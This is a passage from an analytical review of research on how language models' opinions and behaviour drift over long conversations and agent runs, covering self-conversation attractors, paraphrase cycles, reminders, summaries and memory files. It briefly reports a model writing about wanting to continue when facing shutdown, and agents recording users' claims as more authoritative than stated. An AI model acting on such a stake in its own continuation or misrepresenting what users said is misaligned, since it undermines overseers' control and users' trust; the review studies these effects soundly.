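Opinions can drift too. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them something to do and then asked again. In some tests, the models debated a moral or safety question with another model, or faced ten rounds of one-sided persuasion. In others, they read up to 80,000 words of political writing or did their own research online, then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. The researchers also gave the models small tasks in which their choice of action implied an opinion.

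The table shows the percentage of stated opinions and actions that changed for two of the models, both now several generations old.

| Activity | GPT-5, stated | GPT-5, actions | Claude Sonnet 4, stated | Claude Sonnet 4, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7 | 40.6 | 24.9 | 40.0 |
| Persuasion | 72.7 | 43.3 | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| Reading | 13.5 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| Research | 1.7 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 14.9 |

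The reading and research figures have to be compared with a baseline, because a model that supports a statement in 90% of fresh replies would contradict itself in 18% of pairs of replies (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) even if it had read nothing. A consistent shift in one direction is better evidence of drift. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its stated opinions after reading, but its answers overall moved only 7.2 percentage points towards conservative positions after conservative texts, and 1.4 points the other way after progressive ones. Many of the individual changes must have cancelled out, but the reading did cause some drift, since stated opinions generally moved towards the politics of the text.

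Geng, Chen and colleagues suggest that the general slant of a text changes a model more than individual arguments do. They blanked out as many as 200 of the sentences most closely related to a survey question, and this didn't consistently reduce the change.

Under persuasion, stated opinions changed in the first few rounds and then levelled off, but actions kept changing. With conservative texts, the change in opinions generally grew as the reading increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. With progressive texts, opinions usually changed early or not at all. Such continued change needn't be self-reinforcing, because each new round or chapter adds pressure in the same direction.

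The persuasion tests used three random seeds, and the paper reports the combined changes. It notes as a limitation that more seeds are needed to capture how much responses vary. The study therefore shows that context can change a model's responses and actions, but not whether two models given the same book end up with different opinions.

### Where debates end

In all these experiments, much of the context came from outside the model. When a model talks only to a copy of itself, it writes both sides of the conversation, so self-reinforcement should be strongest. Such conversations often end in an attractor, a pattern of behaviour that runs settle into from many different starting points.

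Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had two copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one copy supporting a statement and the other opposing it. They represented each reply as a point in a 384-dimensional space, where similar texts lie close together, and subtracted the average for each topic to make the style of the replies stand out. The debates began in much the same region, but each model's debates then moved towards their own region, even when neither copy had a side to defend.

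Ko and Geiping's main score for how separate these regions are is weaker evidence than it looks. For models A and B, let W(A) and W(B) be the average squared distance of each model's endpoints from their centre, and let D be the distance between the two centres. The score divides the average squared distance between A's endpoints and B's by W(A), where B is the nearest other model. That works out as

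S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + D²) / W(A)

A score above 1 is treated as a sign of separation, but the formula can't produce a score below 1. Two models whose endpoints were scattered identically would both score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

The models' debating styles are better evidence that they differ. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an average of 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, while the next highest model scored 0.12. For agreement, Nemotron scored 0.84 and Grok 4.1 scored 0.12. In the debates without assigned sides, each model's opinion settled at its own level. If every statement of a view strengthened the next, the opinions would have become steadily more extreme instead.

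In the test most relevant to the argument about early chance, Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, and the runs ended in similar regions. This would be unlikely if chance differences early in a debate usually sent it somewhere quite different. But three runs are too few to rule out a less common ending. If one run in five ended elsewhere, a set of three would include no such run 51% of the time. The regions are also broad, so two runs could end in the same one and still differ in ways that matter to a user.

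When two different models debated, their endpoints were on average 24% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least towards its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most. Text from other models can therefore shift a model's attractor.

### Claude in conversation with itself

The best-known attractor is described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the company's tests of the model. Two copies of the model held 200 conversations of 30 turns each, free to talk about anything. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other at length, and most conversations ended with talk of cosmic unity, Sanskrit, emoji or silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not trained the model to behave this way.

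The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation between two copies of Claude, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. This is very strong shared drift. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* proposes a likely explanation, which is that Claude has a slight bias towards such subjects. The bias is barely noticeable in a single reply, but it grows in the same direction in every run because each copy builds on what the other has just written.

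Runs inside one attractor can also differ widely, as in Anthropic's counts of a spiral emoji. The emoji appeared in only 16.5% of the conversations. It averaged 15 uses per conversation, but a single conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 total uses. A chance difference seems to have grown very large in that run, even though the conversation's subject was typical.

The attractor was less common when Claude had a task or role, as in automated safety tests, where about 13% of conversations reached it within 50 turns. When the copies could end their conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase began.

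Later models tend toward other topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 tests for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the most common main topic in 200 conversations per model. This was performativity for Claude Opus 4.6 (about 46%) and the conversation itself for Claude Haiku 4.5 (about 50%). For Opus 4 it was still consciousness, but at only about 35%, far below the figure in the 2025 card, presumably because a conversation can explore consciousness without having it as its main topic.

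Sherwood News' more recent *anthropics mythos gets tired hates bad users and wants to be thanked* reports that Anthropic found episodes of drift to be rarer in Mythos than in other models. In one episode, the model wrote about being shut down: "Preservation is a photograph. I want the thing the photograph is of." Such behaviour isn't shared drift if most runs never show it.

### Paraphrases that go in circles

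Attractors also appear in much simpler tasks. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. Each version came to resemble the one two rounds earlier, rather than moving further and further from the original. In one example, GPT-4o-mini alternated between calling the filibuster "a safeguard" and "a protection".

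When GPT-4o-mini repeatedly paraphrased paragraphs, versions two rounds apart differed by about 20% on average, measured by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. A direct paraphrase differed from its source by 68%. This two-round cycle persisted at higher temperatures, with different prompts and even when switching between four models. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after every round barely weakened the cycle, while swapping words around weakened it more.

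This shows that a process that feeds a model its own output can absorb small disturbances. The result is less informative about long runs, because each round began with only the latest version in the context. Wang and colleagues also sampled ten paraphrases per round and kept the most probable, which removed much of the randomness. Choosing one of the ten at random weakened the cycles.

Chance plays a larger part in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), in which four models rephrased the opening sentences of books, film scripts and news stories 50 times. With greedy decoding, the models soon fell into short loops. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "begin" and "start", while Llama-3.1-8B settled into two sentences about a story and a narrative. With ordinary sampling, the models produced many more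 different sentences before repeating one, and some chains were still producing new ones at the end.

Drift also depends on the task. According to earlier work described in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), repeated paraphrasing may bring texts closer in meaning, while repeated negation may move them further apart.

### When there is more than one attractor

An attractor that every run reaches reduces the spread between runs. If there are two attractors and chance decides which one a run enters, the spread can increase. Suppose every run starts with a bluntness of 5, and 70% of runs end at 2 while 30% end at 8. The average falls to 3.8, and the standard deviation rises from 0 to about 2.7. The runs drift and separate, but they stop separating once they have all settled. The response curves with several stable points behave the same way.

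Geng, Mohamed and colleagues describe this case mathematically for repeated rephrasing. Some sets of sentences are closed, meaning a chain that enters one never leaves. If a chain can reach several closed sets from the same start, which one it ends in depends on chance. They observe chains entering loops in their experiments, but don't report how often chains starting from the same sentence end in different loops.

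Evidence from conversations is suggestive at best. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, describes 30-turn conversations between copies of several models from five starting prompts. Most models ended in roughly the same way each time. GPT-5.2, for instance, kept designing systems and procedures. The endings varied more for the open model OLMo. In one set of five conversations, two became meditative, one consisted of flattery, one stayed on a substantive subject and one turned to cultural material.

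This is what several attractors would look like, but each conversation seems to have had its own starting prompt. The prompts all meant nearly the same thing (one was "Feel free to pursue whatever you want"), but small differences in wording may have changed the ending. The result therefore doesn't show that chance can change the ending when the prompt is identical.

The content of a conversation explains at least part of which pattern appears. *mapping llm attractor states* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek V3 read 1,000 long chat transcripts and was asked after each one what it was feeling. The answers fell into five groups. A simple statistical model given only the transcript predicted the group with accuracy about halfway between guessing and perfect. The remaining gap might be due to chance or to the crudeness of the predictor. A commenter pointed out that the groups might disappear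 if the question were worded differently.

The figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 come from a much larger sample of 200 conversations, about half of which had the same main topic. However, Anthropic varied the wording of the opening instruction, and a conversation could still leave its main topic.

None of these studies shows that chance alone decides which attractor a run enters. An experimenter could test this by starting a few hundred conversations from exactly the same prompt and sorting them by how they end. If they formed several groups, the experimenter could restart some of the runs from successive points to find when each one's ending became settled, and extend the others to see whether runs ever move between groups.

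## What pulls behaviour back

The argument's fourth premise is that nothing pulls a run back to its usual behaviour fast enough. Over a long run, even a weak pull makes a big difference. Let xₜ be how far a run has moved from its usual behaviour after t steps, for example how much blunter it has become. Suppose that each step keeps a share r of this deviation and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1:

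xₜ₊₁ = r xₜ + noise

If r is 1, this is a random walk, which has no tendency to return. If r is below 1, the run goes part of the way back at every step, as Horváth assumes. When all runs start at zero, the standard deviation across runs after n steps is the square root of (1 − r²ⁿ) / (1 − r²), or √n for the random walk.

| Share of deviation kept | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
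| 90% | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 3.0 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| 100% (random walk) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 102% | 3.5 | 36 | over a billion |

In the bottom row, self-reinforcement outweighs the restoring force. The last figure there isn't realistic, because a behaviour such as bluntness has a maximum.

The bottom three rows are nearly the same after ten steps, so an experiment of that length can't show whether runs will keep separating. Many experiments on conversations are not much longer.

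A restoring force pulls behaviour back towards some level. If that level shifts in the same way in every run, the runs can all drift while staying close together.

### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift in conversations settles at a stable level. They gave a test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, the same conversation and compared the probabilities that the two assigned to the next tokens. Their measure of drift at turn t is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

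Dₜ = Σᵧ qₜ(y) ln(qₜ(y) / pₜ(y))

where q is the test model's distribution and p is the reference model's. It is zero when the two are identical. They describe how it changes with the equation

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + gₜ(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

where g is the systematic change, η is random noise and δ is the effect of any reminder. There is a restoring force if g tends to be negative when D is high.

The tests used two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2-7B. In one task, a model had to rewrite a passage eight times as three bullet points in an academic tone, while the user made conflicting requests, such as adding a personal anecdote. In the other, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. In both tasks, the divergence went up and down but didn't keep rising.

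To estimate the stable level of divergence, D, in the rewriting task, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line, a + bD, to the change in D from one turn to the next. Their estimate is the value at which the line crosses zero, −a/b, which was 14.8 for the larger Llama model. They take a negative slope as evidence of a restoring force, but the slope would also be negative if D were a fresh random number at every turn, because lower values would usually follow high ones. The slope would then be about −1, and the line would explain about half of the variance. For the larger Llama model, the slope was −1.05 and the line explained 49%. This suggests that almost none of the divergence carried over between turns, so there was little for a restoring force to undo.

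The estimates are also rough, since eight turns provide only seven turn-to-turn changes. With reminders, the smaller Llama model had a slope of −2.44. According to the fitted equation, its deviations from the estimated level of 17.6 would switch direction and grow by 44% at every turn, so that level isn't stable.

Reminders of the goal seemed to help in the customer simulations. They lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised another model's ratings from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. In the rewriting task, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one.

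This measure could easily miss runs that settle into different behaviour. If one run has become harsh and another gentle, GPT-4.1 predicts each run's next text from that run's own history, so its predictions will probably be harsh for the first and gentle for the second. Both runs could then have a low, stable divergence from GPT-4.1 while growing further apart from each other. GPT-4.1 was also given the original goal, which should help to expose clear departures from it, but many changes in tone or strategy are compatible with the goal. To test whether runs grow apart, Dongre and colleagues would have had to compare one model's predictions after two different histories.

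### Beliefs over twenty steps

Yi and Song (2027), in *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents*, compared one model with itself under different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to an agent and runs its commands. One harness blocked risky commands, for example, while another left out resource-intensive checks. The model then predicted up to 20 further steps of a coding task, with each prediction feeding into the next.

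The average difference between the model's beliefs under the standard harness and under the other harnesses was 0.41 after one step and 0.45 after 20, on a scale from 0 to 1. It fluctuated in between without growing steadily.

Nearly three-quarters of the score at the first step came from two components that had almost no room to grow. The difference in recommended actions stayed at its maximum of 1, and the difference in beliefs about the task's constraints never fell below 0.98. The other three components together showed no steady trend, although the difference in numerical forecasts rose from 0.04 to 0.13.

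The result is weak evidence against the argument about long runs because Yi and Song started with different harnesses rather than small chance differences. The agent also only imagined its steps, and the results of real steps might have corrected its beliefs or driven them further apart.

### Training and reasoning

Training gives a model tendencies that are present in every run. This may be why the models that Lu and colleagues tested stayed close to their usual assistant persona while helping with code.

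Two studies suggest that further training can make a chosen character more stable. In *Open Character Training* (2025), researchers gave models a personality through either training or instructions in the prompt, then told them to drop it. A classifier could still recognise the personality more often when it came from training. The experiment tested whether the personality resists an instruction and did not test whether it stays stable over a long run.

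*Point of Order* (2025) measured how much easier or harder it became to identify speakers from their words between the early and late parts of long simulated public debates. Training on real speakers reduced the average change from 0.128 to 0.080, and results improved in 12 of 18 comparisons. If training made no difference, at least 12 would improve by chance about 12% of the time. Both studies measured how well models kept to a character on average, so they don't show whether training also makes runs more alike.

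Explicit reasoning can also correct mistakes. It removed self-conditioning in the running-total task that Sinha and colleagues used. The benefit depends on the task, however. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models recovered from failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on some step-by-step tasks, but on the logic benchmark LogiQA2 the ordinary models recovered more often and were more accurate.

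### Feedback from the world

An agent's mistakes often have visible results, which gives it a chance to correct them. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in records of agents using websites and desktop programs. In one case, an agent searching for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

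The agents recovered from 725 of the errors, or 52%, without help. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest took 78. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%.

The agents had not recovered from the other 48% when the records ended. An average recovery rate hides this split. If half of all deviations disappear within three steps and the other half never do, the lasting half will still make runs diverge. Task results are consistent with this. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18% when they recovered from some and 21% when they recovered from none. Harder tasks may explain part of the gap.

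Error messages help an agent notice a problem, but they also leave a record of failure in its context. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this record in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They restarted Qwen3-8B from the same point in a task after adding one to three failed actions, with their error messages, to its history. For comparison, they ran it again with neutral text of the same length instead. The failures lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than the neutral text did.

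This is far smaller than the gap in ordinary runs, where the model succeeded 40.1% of the time when its history contained no errors and 6.7% of the time when failures filled at least 40% of it. Most of that gap probably reflects difficult tasks and repeated failures rather than the effect of reading about those failures.

### Correction by the user

Users can also pull a run back, but not reliably. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), the most effective type of correction request fixed 62.1% of wrong answers to answerable questions. When the model had wrongly answered a question that had no answer, only about 20% to 30% of requests worked. For unanswerable questions that the models had handled correctly, asking again led to more errors.

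A suggestion can also keep affecting a model's answers after the user rejects it. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) examines conversations in which ten models failed a task after the user rejected a proposed change, even though they could do the same task when nobody proposed a change. About 60% of the failed answers included the rejected change.

User corrections should reduce the spread between runs if the user holds every run to the same standard. But users who judge by what the model has just written may accept a harsh review in one run and a gentle one in another.

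### Comparing deliberate interventions

Developers can also pull behaviour back themselves, and the table compares four ways of doing so. Few experiments measure spread, so the spread column is based mostly on how each method works.

| Intervention | Shared drift | Spread between runs | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the instructions | Usually slows it | No clear reduction | All earlier text |
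| Delete the model's replies | Removes the part they cause | Should reduce it | Files and the user's messages |
| Summarise the history | May increase it | Depends on the summary | Files and whatever the summary keeps |
| Restart from the first prompt | Undoes it, but it can recur | Removes it, but it can grow again | Files and saved notes |

Deleting or summarising earlier text does not undo its effects. If an agent has edited a file because of a bad guess, the edit remains after the guess has left the context.

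### Repeating the instructions

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of reminders. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Four AI judges scored the student's symptoms from 0 to 54 after every fourth turn.

Some conversations had no intervention. In others, the experimenters repeated the whole description of the student or gave a two-sentence reminder to follow it, either at fixed times or when the score had changed by more than a set amount. In another version, a separate model compared the recent scores with the first ones and wrote a tailored instruction. The table shows the results for the fixed schedules and the tailored instruction.

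| Intervention | Average at start | Average at end | Standard deviation at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Short reminder | 26.9 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| Full description | 26.3 | 13.2 | 10.4 |
| Tailored instruction | 26.6 | 18.9 | 8.9 |

From the second check onwards, short reminders slowed the decline by 22% to 27%, the full description by 35% to 38% and tailored instructions by 87%, but none stopped it. Waiting for the score to change before intervening worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule. The advantage of tailored instructions may be partly artificial, because the model that wrote them had access to the same 18 items that the judges used for scoring.

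Each message stayed in the context for only one reply, and its effect seems to have been brief. The average score rose by 0.8 points between checks with a repeated description and fell by 5.2 points between checks without one, although the second figure includes the steep fall at the start of the conversations.

The interventions reduced shared drift, but the final scores varied more with them than without them. This doesn't establish that reminders push runs apart, because the figures combine four models and two versions of the student, and scores without an intervention had fallen close to zero, leaving less room to vary. Leins and colleagues ran every combination 25 times, so their data could show whether repeated runs of one model became more or less alike.

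The models may have been returning to their ordinary assistant behaviour when they stopped showing the student's symptoms. If so, training pulled their behaviour back towards a character the experimenters didn't want.

Models can break instructions that they can still restate. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), models revised research proposals under repeated pressure to improve them. Their proposals often broke the original constraints, even when the models could recite those constraints almost perfectly. This happened in more than half of the runs for four of the seven models according to one judge, and for six according to another. Asking models to restate the constraints along the way helped only some of them.

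### Rewriting the model's history

Telling a model to ignore earlier replies that are causing a problem can make its answers less accurate. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) reports that, on questions about videos, this instruction lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 58.0% to 54.7% over 300 conversations. For several models, removing or masking the replies worked about as well as having a user point out which answers were wrong.

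Deleting every reply is too crude for many tasks. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes a more careful method. A second model reads only the user's messages and writes a description of what the user wants, then checks the first model's work against it. If it finds a problem, the software replaces the conversation with the description and a list of the work that passed the check.

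The researchers tested this on the tasks that Laban and colleagues had split into pieces. Replacing the whole history with the rebuilt one raised accuracy from 56.1% to 75.7% on a full set of database problems, and from 83% to 92% on programming problems. Ordinary summaries didn't help. When asked only to summarise faithfully, a model wrote 340 summaries without pointing out any errors, so the errors passed into the new context.

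The second model was also easily misled by the first model's replies. When it could see them while working out what the user wanted, accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems fell from 80% to 40%. Telling it to rely only on the user's messages didn't fix this.

Rebuilding the history removes almost everything the model has written, whether or not it is harmful. In one test, it removed 97.6% of the false statements researchers had planted. In another, with nothing planted, it kept only 5 of 66 passages from the model's own replies. This loss matters most for agents. When they had to use tools to solve customers' phone problems, deleting all their replies reduced their success rate to zero, because it also deleted the results of their commands. The most cautious form of rebuilding scored 7 to 12 points lower than leaving the history alone.

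These experiments measured accuracy, not spread, but deleting the model's earlier replies should reduce spread. If the user has sent the same messages in every run, deletion leaves every run with the same context, so the only remaining variation is between newly generated replies. In a real conversation, the user's messages would still reflect some of the differences between runs, because users react to what the model writes.

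### Starting again

A restart replaces a run with a new one from the same prompt. It can fix an unlucky run, but it doesn't change the model's usual behaviour. *Not One Belief* (2026) gives an example with 81 general knowledge questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly and kept getting wrong when asked again. Asking them in a fresh chat corrected none of the answers, while giving the model the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. For the same reason, Lee's estimate of the benefit from restarting agents is probably too high.

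Agents also need their files and programs restored. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the context and the working environment together, so that an agent can return to an earlier point in both while keeping information from its previous attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method, in which the agent keeps a written reflection on what went wrong. Both methods improved average performance on long tasks. But a reflection that blames the wrong cause would carry the original mistake into the new attempt.

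### What a summary carries forward

The same can happen when software summarises an agent's history to save space. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary is a new text, which can change what seems settled and how cautious the agent should be. An early guess can remain in the summary after the text it came from is gone. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so each can lose more of the original information but cannot recover it, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains.

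Some of this loss is shared drift. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gave a model 20 unusual project requirements, such as using Python 3.11 instead of 3.12. On average, 91% survived one summary, 62% two and 46% three. Common defaults tended to replace the lost requirements. Repeated summaries might therefore make runs more alike while moving them all away from what the user wanted. This isn't true of every behaviour, since Ding and colleagues found that compaction made little difference on average to how much a model sounded like the usual assistant.

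Summaries can also weaken corrections. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) sampled an agent's next action 24 times with recent events in full and 24 times with a summary of them. The summarised events still affected the agent's next action, but less strongly. They included failed commands and changes to the user's goal, the kinds of event that should bring an agent back on course.

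### What a memory file carries forward

A memory file can carry a deviation into a new conversation. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models in two agent programs that save notes about the user. In one task, a user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and named a method for keeping everything. The agent saved this as the user's preference. The experimenters then erased the conversation and asked for a guide to help a client get rid of clutter. The agent recommended the user's method.

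Across 1,600 tasks per model and program, later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. The agents chose what to save, so some of the gap may come from the kinds of claim they saved. In 38.8% of runs, the agent also wrote the claim down as more authoritative than the user had presented it.

A saved note could make a brief chance difference last. If one run happens to record a claim and another doesn't, the note remains after both conversations are erased. How often this happens by chance is unclear, because Mao and colleagues report how often each model saved notes across different tasks, not across repeated runs of the same task.

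In tests with one model, MiniMax-M3, editing the stored note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation. It reduced reliance on the claim from 36.3% to 30.3% in one program and from 37.9% to 31.6% in the other. A strong instruction not to save the claim lowered reliance to the level seen in runs with no saved note.
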